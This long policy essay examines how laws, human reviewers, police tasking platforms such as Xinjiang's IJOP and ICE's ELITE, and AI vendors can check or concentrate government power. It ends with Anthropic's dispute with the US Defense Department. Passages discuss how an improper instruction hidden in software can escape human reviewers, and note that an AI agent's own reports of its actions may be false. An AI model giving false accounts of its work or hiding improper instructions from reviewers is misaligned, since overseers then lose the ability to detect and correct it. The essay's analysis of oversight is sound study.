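Some other duties do apply to the system as a whole. The table shows how they would apply to the fraud manager who lowers a cutoff from 90 to 80, suspending 40,000 more housing claims. The table assumes that each rule covered the agency and was already in force.

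| Duty | What triggers it | Would the lower cutoff trigger it? | Who could block the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR impact assessment | High-risk processing; a later change in the risk | Probably, because many more people could lose money | The data-protection authority, if it intervenes |
| AI Act conformity assessment | A substantial modification of the system | Probably not, if the provider had planned for an adjustable cutoff | Usually the provider, which assesses itself |
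| AI Act fundamental-rights assessment | First use by a public body; later changes to what it described | Possibly | Nobody automatically; the agency notifies an authority |
| Canadian impact assessment | Launch; a change in function or scope | Unclear, because the system still does the same job | Senior officials or ministers, for launches at the upper levels |
| German rules on tax risk systems | Setting the details of the system | Yes, if the cutoff is one of those details | The federal finance ministry or the state concerned |
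| US rule-making procedure | A new binding rule | Only if a court considers the cutoff to be one | A court |

The German tax rule is the clearest exception to the general pattern. For taxes that the states collect for the federal government, including income tax, the states' finance ministries must agree on the details of the risk-management system with the federal ministry. Different parties may run these ministries. The law also requires tax offices to send a sufficient number of randomly chosen returns to officials, which could reveal a change that doesn't show in the risk scores. But the details stay secret where publishing them would help tax evaders, so the public depends on the two levels of government to watch each other.

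Canada's directive also requires approval before some systems operate, from a department's deputy head at the third impact level and from the Treasury Board at the fourth. The Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers, so requiring its approval would stop a reckless manager but do much less to stop a cabinet that wanted the change. The American memo has the same weakness, because the officials who assess systems, waive requirements and supervise compliance serve the president.

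Administrative law sometimes applies to software changes. US agencies normally have to publish a proposed binding rule and consider public comments before adopting it. But ICE could describe its altered detention tool as advisory, and a benefits agency would probably describe a new fraud cutoff as an internal setting. Challengers would then have to persuade a court that the changes amounted to binding rules.

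Requiring publication is a weaker check than requiring approval, but it can give other people the information they need to object. The AI Act lets a provider declare that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow task. The Commission wanted to stop requiring providers to register such systems in the EU database. The legislators kept the requirement and only simplified the entry, as Cooley notes. A journalist could learn from an entry that the housing agency used a fraud score, but probably not that the cutoff had moved from 90 to 80.

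Courts and independent regulators can stop a whole system. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government data to look for welfare fraud, because it did not protect privacy adequately and was too opaque to check. Civil-society groups had brought the case, so the ruling did not depend on individual appeals. Data-protection authorities, which the GDPR requires to be independent of the government, can also ban an agency from processing personal data. Such a ban could halt the housing agency's suspensions for everyone. But the regulator would first have to learn about the new cutoff, and the agency must consult it in advance only if the agency's own assessment finds a high risk that the agency cannot reduce.

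## Whether human reviewers check or rubber-stamp

Lawmakers who require a human reviewer assume that the reviewer will notice when the software is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, bills and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by software, 14 stressed that staff must be free to disagree with it, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argued that people are poor at catching the software's mistakes, and that their presence makes flawed systems look safe.

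Much of the evidence for the first objection concerns automation bias. An official makes an omission error by failing to act because the software raised no alarm, and a commission error by following wrong advice despite evidence against it. London police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. Explanations can make it worse. In some experiments, people trusted wrong recommendations more when the software explained them. That could be a particular problem with AI agents, which can write a fluent explanation for almost any decision.

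Green's second objection is that human oversight shifts blame for the software's errors onto the people using it. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial-recognition match, the companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the officers, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Courts have also relied on human discretion to justify using software they doubted. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score cannot improve sentencing if judges are not allowed to let it change their decisions.

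Some of this evidence comes from experiments with members of the public. Officials at work behave less uniformly.

### Job centres in Poland and police in Spain

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could apply for. Staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the program gave every answer a score from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. Staff could change the category, but they left it unchanged in 99.4 per cent of cases.

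*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), which drew on interviews, documents and statistics, found that staff were critical of the program but reluctant to overrule it, so what looks like rubber-stamping was not simply trust. Some worked around the program without openly correcting its result. One question in the interview with jobseekers, about the main obstacle to finding work, had 22 possible answers, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG. A clerk who picked a different answer could have changed the category without recording an override, and the statistics would have counted the case as agreement.

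HIIG notes that the rules also made it difficult to change a person's category. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) identifies four influences on how staff oversee such a program: policy, the organization, professional norms and the technology. The 99.4 per cent figure therefore reflects the conditions in Polish job centres as much as what the clerks thought of each case.

Spanish police use a program called VioGén to estimate the danger to women who report violence by a partner. Officers ask a set of questions, and the program rates the risk of further abuse from none to extreme. Police make occasional, discreet checks on women with the lowest ratings and give alarm buttons to those with the highest, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

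Police officers accept about 95 per cent of Viogén's risk scores, although they are trained to overrule the program when the evidence calls for it, officials said in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). Eticas' outside audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives the same figure. But AlgorithmWatch traces it to a 2014 study, so all three accounts may rest on that one measurement.

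Accepting a score that is too low can be fatal. Since 2007, partners or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. The New York Times found that in a judicial review of 98 of those killings, 55 of the women had been scored as negligible or low risk. That share would be less alarming if most women assessed received such scores. It also does not show how often the officer had evidence that should have led to a higher score.

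About 8 per cent of women with a negligible rating later reported further harm, compared with 14 per cent of those with a low rating. An officer who accepted every negligible rating would therefore seem right more than nine times out of ten and get little practice at spotting the exceptions. The Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the program in January 2025, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

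### What an override rate can show

Two offices can have the same low override rate even if only one of them checks the decisions it reviews. Suppose each office reviews 1,000 decisions, 40 of which are wrong, and each changes 40 decisions. Reviewers in the first office read the files, while those in the second change a few results to appear to be doing their job.

| Per 1,000 decisions | Office that reads the files | Office that guesses |
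|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 40 | 40 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Mistakes corrected | 36 | 4 |
| Correct decisions made wrong | 4 | 36 |
| Wrong after review | 8 | 72 |

An office that approved everything unread would leave 40 wrong decisions, fewer than the office that guesses. Telling these offices apart requires knowing which decisions were wrong. Few agencies know this, so the most informative research comes from a computer fault, randomized trials and later records of what happened to people.

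### Child-protection workers who corrected the software

The computer fault occurred in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each family's risk from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had shown some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova) used the fault to study 10,946 reports from after the launch.

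The workers used the tool but did not follow it blindly. The share of reports they investigated rose from 65 to 77 per cent for the families that the tool rated most likely to lose a child to foster care, and fell from 61 to 49 per cent for the others. But they investigated more often when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct. The county was also more likely to offer services to the families whose scores were too low, or to reopen an old case, which suggests that the workers were right to be worried.

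The workers may have caught these mistakes because they could hear the caller's account and open the original records, which contained the correct figures. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and Fogliato and colleagues could not tell whether people hired later would do as well. The fault also did not affect families at random, so those with scores that were too low may have differed from the others in ways any attentive worker would notice.

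Workers seem to have been less independent when they needed permission to disagree with the tool. The tool flagged the highest-risk reports, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close them. In 41 cases, the flag appeared by mistake. Workers investigated these reports more often than similar reports without a flag, and the investigations led to help less often. With so few cases, this is only weak evidence of commission errors.

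Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool in a randomized trial covering 4,681 cases in another US county. Teams of about five social workers discussed each reported family, and for a randomly chosen group they could also look at the family's risk score. They looked at the score in at least 73 per cent of those cases. Children in that group later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

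The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score prompted them to think about what had recently changed in a family, which was not in the tool's data. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the tool than the tool would have done alone. They had to simulate the tool's decisions for this comparison, because they could not legally or practically let software decide by itself.

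### Judges, admissions officers and Swedish caseworkers

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research, found that American judges often override risk scores and found no sign that they rely on them too heavily. In Virginia, the scores' influence on sentencing declined over time. The review also covers the first randomized field trial, with 1,891 cases. Judges who saw a score followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time, but their error rates in predicting who would reoffend did not differ significantly from those of judges who saw none.

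A judge can therefore agree with a recommendation without being influenced by it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, by Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), tested this influence more directly at a selective US university. Two equally accurate models scored 19,545 applications but put more than 70 per cent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each application, the admissions officer saw one model's score, chosen at random. Seeing the more favourable score made almost no difference to an applicant's chance of admission. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university never used the score as a cutoff.

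Reviewers who override recommendations do not always make better decisions. Green cites evidence that judges often override recommendations to release people, and that they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Lee and colleagues report that Sele and Chugunova found human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. If this is common, human review gives the least protection to people who receive those recommendations.

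At the Swedish employment service, software recommends to experienced staff whether a jobseeker should search alone or join a support programme. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) studied 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers. The booking system assigned jobseekers to caseworkers more or less at random, so the caseworkers' results can be compared. On average, caseworkers departed from the recommendation in 13.5 per cent of cases.

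Only 20 per cent of the caseworkers were better than the software at choosing people who would find work on their own. The people whom caseworkers sent to search alone had an employment rate 1.3 percentage points lower than if the software had chosen the same number. Jobseekers also found work less often when their caseworker frequently departed from the software's advice.

These results are striking because the software was poor. The agency estimated the software's accuracy at 68 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for random classification, and replaced it in 2023. But the caseworkers may have had aims other than predicting who would find a job. When they cited good job prospects as their reason for overriding the software, they tended to be right. They also gave more programme places to people born in Sweden, whom the software had recommended less often than their prospects justified.

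Unlike the Swedish caseworkers, the child-protection teams discussed each family in a group. They also saw a score, whereas the caseworkers saw only a category. These studies don't show which difference mattered, or whether child protection simply suits human judgement better.

### When reviewers have 2.4 minutes per case

All these officials had some time to think. Suppose instead that software produces 4,000 decisions a day and an agency employs 20 people to review them, so each reviewer gets 200 cases. In an eight-hour day without breaks, a reviewer would have 2.4 minutes per case to open the file, read it, compare it with the result and write down a reason for any change.

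If a proper check takes five minutes, as in the American food-benefit cases, the 20 reviewers can check 1,920 cases a day. Checking all 4,000 would take 42 people. If 200 of the decisions are wrong and the reviewers check a random 1,920, they will find at most about 96 mistakes. Checking every file at twice the speed would find more only if the reviewers still spotted over 48 per cent of the mistakes. The agency could also limit review to refusals. If there were 400 a day, each would get 24 minutes, but nobody would look at improper approvals.

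Some officials doubt that government has the staff to review AI output at all. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that staffing cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back to staff.

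Rojas said agents should have minimal privileges and a minimal role. He thought an agency should let them run without a person only if it has a good framework for managing risk, has analysed its networks and keeps a "demilitarized zone", a buffer between its internal systems and the internet. He also wanted continuous monitoring and more regulation of AI. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed and favoured keeping humans in the loop. He compared AI to a gun that an adult gives to a child, because the adult is still responsible for the consequences. Other officials at the event mostly talked about governing AI without taking a side on human review.

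Rojas's conditions would limit the damage from a hacked or malfunctioning agent, but they would do little for a farmer whose claim the agent wrongly refused. An agent needs very few privileges to refuse a claim. Staff would also need the log of the agent's actions, because the agent's own reports may be false.

### Catching mistakes and resisting orders

The research so far concerns wrong decisions, such as a risk score that is too low or a jobseeker who gets the wrong kind of help. To limit a leader's power, a reviewer would also have to notice and resist an improper instruction built into the system. A reviewer who is excellent at catching mistakes could still miss such an instruction.

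Suppose a minister has the housing agency's software look for missing documents only in districts that vote for the opposition. Every tenant it suspends is in fact missing a document. A perfectly careful reviewer would approve every suspension, because each one follows the rules. Tenants in other districts who are missing the same document never appear in the reviewer's queue.

A reviewer could discover this only by seeing a pattern across cases. If every address is in the same few districts, the reviewer might notice within a morning. But suppose the districts contain a tenth of all tenants, and the minister has the software search just hard enough there to raise their share of suspensions to a fifth. A reviewer with 200 randomly chosen files would then see about 40 from those districts instead of about 20, a difference that would almost never happen by chance. To notice it, the reviewer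 would have to know the normal share and keep count, with 2.4 minutes for each file. If the software sent each district's files to a different reviewer, none of them would see anything odd.

Someone who notices the pattern must also be able to stop the suspensions altogether, because reversing individual ones leaves the instruction in place. That person needs protection from dismissal and someone outside the ministry to tell, such as an auditor, a court or a parliamentary committee, because their own superior may have given the instruction.

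None of the studies in this section tested whether officials would do any of this. The case of the ICE detention tool comes closer, but many of the officers there already favoured detention. The Polish clerks show that staff may resist a program they dislike, but they resisted quietly, one case at a time, and so could not have alerted anyone else. An agency could test its reviewers directly by putting an unlawful instruction into a training copy of its system and recording how many people report it and how long they take.

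### How agencies could improve review

One proposed remedy is to have reviewers decide each case before they see the software's result. Green considers this promising, while Fogliato and colleagues describe the experimental results as mixed. Deciding first also takes longer, because the reviewer has to work out every case from the beginning. An agency with 4,000 cases a day could do this only for a sample.

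Having reviewers decide even a sample of cases independently would help detect improper instructions. If they normally disagree with the software in 4 per cent of those cases, and the figure jumps to 12 per cent one month, somebody has probably changed the software. This works only if the reviewers still apply the old standard. It would also miss the minister's search for missing documents, because the reviewers would agree with every suspension. To detect that, they would need to check a sample of tenants whom the software had left alone.

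Agencies often make it more work for reviewers to disagree with a system's advice than to follow it. In Allegheny County a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged report, and Swedish caseworkers had to give a reason for some overrides but not for following the advice. An agency could reverse this by having a second person recheck a random 2 per cent of approved decisions and requiring the first reviewer to explain any mistake they had missed. At 4,000 cases a day, that means about 80 checks. At five minutes each, they would take just under seven hours, or roughly one extra employee. There seems to be little direct evidence on whether such audits make reviewers more careful, but they would at least let the agency estimate how many mistakes its reviewers miss, which it cannot do from an override rate.

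The agency could also slip files with known mistakes into the queue and count how many each reviewer catches, which would soon expose anyone who approves everything. But if most reviewers miss the mistakes, the likely cause is the workload, and disciplining them would repeat what happened in Detroit, where officers took the blame for a system their chief had chosen.

Green would rely less on individual reviewers. He proposes that before using software, an agency publish a written justification for it, with evidence that any human oversight works, and get approval after a public review. This rule would have made it harder to launch Michigan's fraud software. It would restrain a minister only if it also covered later changes to a system's instructions.

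## Data platforms that assign tasks and targets to officers

A tasking platform is software that combines data and assigns officers their next task or target. It can centralize control over police and immigration work even though officers still visit homes, question people and make arrests. The agency may need as many officers as before, but fewer of its people choose the targets.

### From joined records to a finished task

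Suppose a police force wants to find people who have missed court hearings. A platform matches the court's list with the vehicle register and a utility company's customer addresses. It ranks the people by the seriousness of the charge and how likely each address is to be right. It sends the top name to an officer's phone with a photo and an address. The officer visits and selects "arrested", "not at home" or "moved away" from a menu. The platform updates the record and shows a supervisor how many tasks each officer has finished.

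Without the platform, a sergeant in each station might have decided whom to look for first. The sergeant might have known the area well, or put a friend's name last. Whoever sets the platform's ranking makes that decision for every station. If that person ranked unpaid fines above violent offences, each officer would just see a different name at the top of the screen.

Whoever chooses the databases, the answers on the menu and the measure of performance also has some control over what officers do. An officer who thinks an arrest would be unlawful will find it harder to report this if the menu has no option for it.

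### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

The most detailed public account of a tasking platform concerns the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) in Xinjiang, a region in north-west China with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cites estimates that by 2019 the authorities there held up to a million people in "political education" camps. Human Rights Watch had obtained a copy of the app that police and other officials used to receive tasks from the IJOP, and a Berlin security company reverse-engineered it.

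The researchers could read the app's source code and recreate many of its screens, but they did not log in or connect to the central system. Their findings therefore show the app's instructions to officials in late 2017, but not how often officials followed them. The two companies behind the platform and the app did not answer a letter from Human Rights Watch.

The platform gathered data from cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity meters and officials' home visits. When something looked irregular, the platform sent an official an "investigative mission" with a form to fill in.

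| What triggered the mission | What the official had to find out |
|---|---|
| A household used an unusual amount of electricity | Whether the cause was new appliances, renovation, farming or tools with no domestic use |
| Someone other than the registered owner bought petrol for a car | Whether the driver had borrowed, hired or bought it |
| The system lost track of a vehicle | Whether it had left Xinjiang, was under repair or had a new owner |
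| A person stayed abroad "too long" | Which country, for what reason and with which contacts |
| A relative got a new phone number | Why the relative had done so |

The app also listed 36 types of people for special attention. They included people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm", seldom used their front door, or had stopped using a smartphone. Officials had to record whether people used any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp. Much of this behaviour was legal under Chinese law.

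Most of the rules seemed simple, such as investigating whenever a car's driver was not its owner. Human Rights Watch could not tell how far the central platform used more advanced analysis, although the authorities advertised a sophisticated system. As with Robodebt, a crude rule could affect a whole population once the government had joined the data and could act on the results.

Officials kept some discretion. An official sent to ask about electricity use could choose "renovation" as the reason and record that the case needed no further investigation. Officials had less discretion at checkpoints, because the app told them whether to collect a person's information, hold the person for questioning or make an immediate arrest.

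The platform also monitored the officials. The app logged their location when they submitted information. Its "leader supervision" screen let superiors follow their progress, and its "my score" screen rated how well they completed their tasks. Human Rights Watch did not establish whether officials scored better by reporting more people as suspicious. But the government was also detaining officials it considered disloyal, so those who cleared many families had strong reason to worry.

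Officers who enforced the results did not always know the reasons for them. A former detainee, whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim, set off an alarm when he entered a shopping mall a week after his release. Police took him to a station, where he protested that they had released him as innocent. An officer told him to avoid public places because "they update the list every day", speaking of the list as something other people controlled.

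### Immigration enforcement in the United States

ICE, the US immigration agency whose detention tool stopped recommending release in 2017, also uses software to find people to arrest. The data-analysis company Palantir has run ICE's Investigative Case Management system since 2014. Agents can use it to look up a person's schooling, relatives, employment, phone records and addresses, according to *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump’s Abusive Removal Campaign* (Feng and Stanley, 2026), an American Civil Liberties Union overview.

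In April 2025 ICE paid Palantir about $30 million to extend that system into ImmigrationOS. ICE's notice, reproduced in HigherGov's *Investigative Case Management*, lists three functions: choosing and ranking people for arrest, tracking in near real time who leaves the country voluntarily, and organizing deportations from identification to removal. Its stated priorities are members of transnational criminal organizations, violent criminals and people who have overstayed visas. ICE wanted a prototype by 25 September 2025, and that day it awarded Palantir further work on licences and maintenance, ExecutiveGov reported.

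ICE did not hold a competition for ImmigrationOS because it said only Palantir could do the work. It added the system to a 2022 order that can run until September 2027 and whose potential value has grown from $95.9 million to $159.4 million, according to HigherGov. The platform is still expanding. In October 2026, ICE published its decision to cancel a competition for the system that tracks visa screening and move that system onto Palantir's software (Tang, 2026, *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition*).

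The tool closest to officers in the field is ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement). 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* revealed in January 2026 that it shows potential targets on a map, with a dossier on each and a "confidence score" for the person's address. The addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services, among other sources. Feng and Stanley also list the citizenship agency and what is probably a commercial data broker as sources. Five ICE officials told Loftus that ELITE comes installed on every deportation officer's phone (*ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, 2026).

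Accounts of how officers use ELITE conflict. Palantir (2026) wrote in a March letter that ELITE finds the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final removal orders or serious criminal charges, and is not meant for picking out places where many people could be detained. But according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, an ICE official testified in Oregon that officers would go to "a more dense population" rather than to a house with one pin and perhaps a 10 per cent chance that the person lived there. The digital-rights group EFF points out that ELITE's user guide also describes a mode for special operations, in which operators turn off the filters to display every target in a dataset.

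Both accounts could be true, since Palantir described the tool's purpose and the official described how officers used it. But the guide makes Palantir's description look incomplete, because a tool meant only for finding named individuals would have little need for a mode that displays a whole group.

An officer who needs many arrests has reason to prefer dense areas. A block of flats with 30 pins at 50 per cent confidence would yield 15 arrests on average, compared with a tenth of an arrest for a single pin at 10 per cent. ICE officers have admitted in court to having arrest quotas, according to Techdirt's *ICE Officers Admit To Arrest Quotas During Court Testimony* (2026). With a quota and a map, headquarters can steer officers towards a neighbourhood without naming it. For instance, adding a database with up-to-date addresses for poor households would raise the confidence scores in poor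 areas and probably lead to more raids there.

Density can also mislead officers. ICE agents testified that the app counted people with an "immigration nexus". Feng and Stanley explain that this means anyone who has dealt with an immigration agency, including naturalized citizens. A block full of naturalized citizens could look like a promising target even if ICE could deport almost nobody in it.

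Headquarters can also choose targets more directly. According to the user guide, special operations are aimed at "groups of pre-defined aliens specifically targeted by Leadership for action". Leaders choose the group, the software finds the addresses, and officers decide which doors to knock on and whom to stop.

The Department of Homeland Security itself classified ELITE as a tool that produces address data, not as a principal basis for significant decisions, and it promises human checks on the results. Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026) explain in *From Records to Raids* that this classification exempts ELITE from the stricter requirements of the White House's 2025 AI memo. An address alone does not determine a person's right to stay in the country, but officers can use it to choose whose street to visit, and an arrest may follow.

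Officials at Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, improperly gave ICE data about millions of people in January 2026. ICE then passed the data to Palantir, according to court filings cited in an NPR report copied by Stealth Edit Watch. Palantir said the dataset had since been deleted. It says that government agreements and privacy law govern any data sharing, and that it is not building a master database. It also says ELITE's data help officers check whether a court has blocked someone's removal, which should prevent some wrongful arrests.

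### Whether officers follow the software

Police officers often ignore software when nobody makes them use it. Plainfield, New Jersey, bought predictions of where crimes would occur, but a police captain told The Markup in 2023 that he doubted the department had used them much, if at all. The predictions were also poor. Fewer than 100 of the 23,631 that The Markup examined matched a reported crime. RAND researchers ran a trial of predictive policing in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2012 and found no significant effect on property crime. They suspected this was partly because police districts did not carry out the plan in full.

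Brayne and Christin (2021), two sociologists who observed a large American police department and a criminal court, found that staff resisted more quietly, by dragging their feet or obscuring the data that managers could use to monitor them. In a 2023 experiment by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, Dutch police officers were more likely to follow an AI recommendation that matched their own judgement, and an explanation from the software made no difference. ICE officers had treated their detention tool's advice in much the same way.

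The Xinjiang app scored officers on every task, which none of these police forces did. Supervision probably explains much of the difference in compliance, though nobody has measured compliance in Xinjiang.

Time pressure can have the same effect as obedience. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its partner Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. An unnamed intelligence officer said he had spent 20 seconds on each target. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

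### What an officer can see from one task

An officer may carry out a task that looks reasonable without knowing that it belongs to an improper campaign. Suppose a police force has 1,000 officers, and each gets ten tasks a week. Members of a trade union that the government dislikes make up 0.3 per cent of the population, so about 30 of the 10,000 weekly tasks would normally concern them. Someone at headquarters changes how the platform ranks tasks so that 300 do. Every task comes with a valid reason, such as an unpaid fine.

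| Who is looking | Tasks seen each week | Union members before the change | Union members after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer | 10 | One every 33 weeks | One every three weeks |
| A station of 50 officers | 500 | One or two a week | 15 a week |
| Headquarters | 10,000 | 30 a week | 300 a week |

If the tasks are spread at random, about three officers in four will meet no union members in a given week, and only about 35 of the 1,000 will meet two or more. Even those 35 might not notice, because the task lists a name, an address and an unpaid fine but doesn't mention union membership. Each officer could honestly testify that all their own visits were justified.

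A station has a much better chance of noticing the pattern, provided its officers talk to each other and somebody recognizes the names. A sergeant who handed out the work each morning would have seen all 500 tasks. When the force sends tasks straight to officers' phones, it bypasses the sergeant, who is the person outside headquarters best placed to see the pattern.

A platform's design affects how much officers can learn. In Xinjiang, officials needed a superior's approval to open someone's full profile. ELITE shows officers more. The official in Oregon described it as "basically a map of the United States", so an ICE officer can see that targets cluster in certain areas. The map alone would not show why leaders chose a group or which people they left out.

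New officers may be the least able to notice a change. ICE added more than 12,000 employees as it introduced ELITE, and one recruit told Loftus that the app is among the first new officers receive. Some got access before their background checks were complete. Officers who learn the job through the app can't compare it with an earlier way of working, unlike the child-protection workers in Allegheny County who caught their software's mistakes.

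### Whether the records help courts

Central tasking could make abuses easier to prove, because a platform can store every task, the officer who received it and the officer's response, while a sergeant's spoken order leaves no record. Palantir says its software keeps an "indelible audit log" of all activity, which investigators can use to find misuse. Such a log could show that an officer looked up a former partner. It could also help settle the dispute about ELITE by showing whether officers searched for named people or for dense neighbourhoods before a raid.

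Outsiders have learned about ELITE mainly from leaked documents and an official's testimony, not from its logs. 404 Media reported that the legal group Just Futures Law has sued for contracts, training material and communications with Palantir. According to Loftus, the government never published the privacy assessment the law requires for ELITE. EFF argues that logs protect people only if somebody uses them to detect harm and change the system, and notes that authoritarian governments have often kept thorough records of their own abuses. Xinjiang's platform recorded a great deal, but China has no independent courts that could use the records against the government.

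Officers can also enter false information in the records. Mustafa Kasubhai, a federal judge in Oregon, had ordered ICE officers to make no arrest without a warrant unless the person's own circumstances showed that they were likely to escape, which an address score does not measure. The government appealed in April 2026 (Yoder, *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, 2026). At a hearing that September, an ICE officer admitted writing false information in an arrest report (OPB, *Federal judge to decide if ICE violated court order over warrantless arrests*, 2026). Kasubhai later found that ICE had violated his order and that its reports of warrantless arrests were unreliable. He wrote that written declarations are not enough "when witnesses are willing to lie" (Rahman, *Judge calls for more ICE agents on witness stand*, 2026).

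A platform would have stored the false report just as it would a true one. The court learned the truth because it could question the officer under oath, which it could not have done with software. A separate automatic record, such as the time and place of each search in the app, might still help lawyers decide what to ask.

The same log can also weaken officers who object to their orders. In a paper office, a caseworker could quietly leave a file in a drawer, but on a data platform a supervisor can see an unfinished task within hours. Whether central records restrain an agency's leaders therefore depends on who else can read them. A government could send a court or an independent inspector a copy of the task log that the agency cannot edit, and the history of changes to the ranking. In the trade-union example, an inspector who compared the names in the log with the union's membership list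 would find the 300 tasks within an afternoon.

### Work that still needs willing people

Software can select a target, find an address, plan a route and check that an officer went there, but people still have to knock on the door, search phones, question families, use force and guard prisoners. China had sent 200,000 officials from government offices and state companies to visit homes in Xinjiang since 2014. One official complained that colleagues worked on the platform's tasks until their eyes were red. Human Rights Watch doubted that the authorities could sustain so much labour, though it expected them to automate some of the data collection.

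Officers can still spare people by reporting that nobody was at home, since a location log can show that an officer went to a house but not whether anyone was there. A platform makes isolated refusals less effective because it can send the same task to another officer. If one officer in ten would let a particular person go, that person has a 10 per cent chance of escaping one visit, but only a 1 per cent chance of escaping two visits by different officers chosen at random. Refusal works better when it is widespread. If half the officers would let the person go, the chance of escaping both visits is 25 per cent.

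Some kinds of control need fewer people for each person controlled. After police stopped him again at a checkpoint, Alim spent the next weeks at home because he did not want to return to the police station. He stayed there without a guard at his door because he knew officers would come when the alarm rang.

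## Private vendors as control points

Private companies run many of the systems that governments now depend on. Palantir supplies the map on ICE officers' phones, and Microsoft, IBM and Google Cloud are among the partners in the UAE's shared platform for AI agents. A supplier can become a control point without holding public office. Its power depends mostly on its contract and on whose computers run the software.

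### Six kinds of power

The table applies to a vendor that provides a language model to the hypothetical housing agency. The speeds are estimates.

| What the vendor can do | How quickly it acts | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off access | Within minutes if the model runs on the vendor's computers; normally not at all if the agency runs its own copy | A notice period; a tested substitute; a copy on government computers |
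| Change the model | At once on the vendor's computers; otherwise when the agency installs a new version | A fixed version; the agency's own tests before each change |
| Set terms of use | At signing or renewal; in between, only if the vendor can detect a breach | Terms fixed for the whole contract; a court or arbitrator for disputes |
| Employ the only people who understand the system | Over months, when something breaks or the contract ends | Documentation; trained agency staff; the right to hire another company for maintenance |
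| Keep the workings secret | Whenever a claimant, auditor or court asks for reasons | Audit rights; a duty to disclose to courts |
| See the data | At once, and perhaps without the agency knowing | Encryption keys that only the agency holds; government computers; a ban on reuse |

An agency that uses a vendor's model over the internet could lose access in the middle of a working day. The vendor could also change, without telling anyone, how the agent reads a lease, as happened with the models that Simpson and colleagues tested. An agency that has its own copy of the model avoids both problems until it wants a newer one.

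Vendors' slower powers attract less attention but can be harder to escape, as ICE's reliance on Palantir for ImmigrationOS suggests. An agency can avoid such dependence by buying the right to let a competitor maintain the system, but it has to do so at the start, while several vendors are still bidding. In August 2025, the US Defense Department published a guide to acquiring such rights in military AI. Within five months it was in a dispute with a key supplier. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026) argues that the dispute exposed a conflicted strategy.

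### Anthropic and the Defense Department

That supplier was Anthropic, whose Claude models US defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. Its terms let the Defense Department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software could select a target and fire without human involvement. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail what followed.

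In autumn 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave him three days to agree. If he refused, the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

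The next afternoon President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The federal personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury removed the company's models within about a week. The Defense Department allowed itself as long as six months to stop, presumably because it had built Claude into more of its work.

A memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael justified the designation partly by warning that Anthropic might disable Claude, or alter its behaviour, during a military operation. But Anthropic gave the California court unrebutted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. It could not see the department's prompts either. To change the model, it had to train a new one, which the department and its cloud providers would test before use. The government eventually backed away from the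 claim that Anthropic had secret access.

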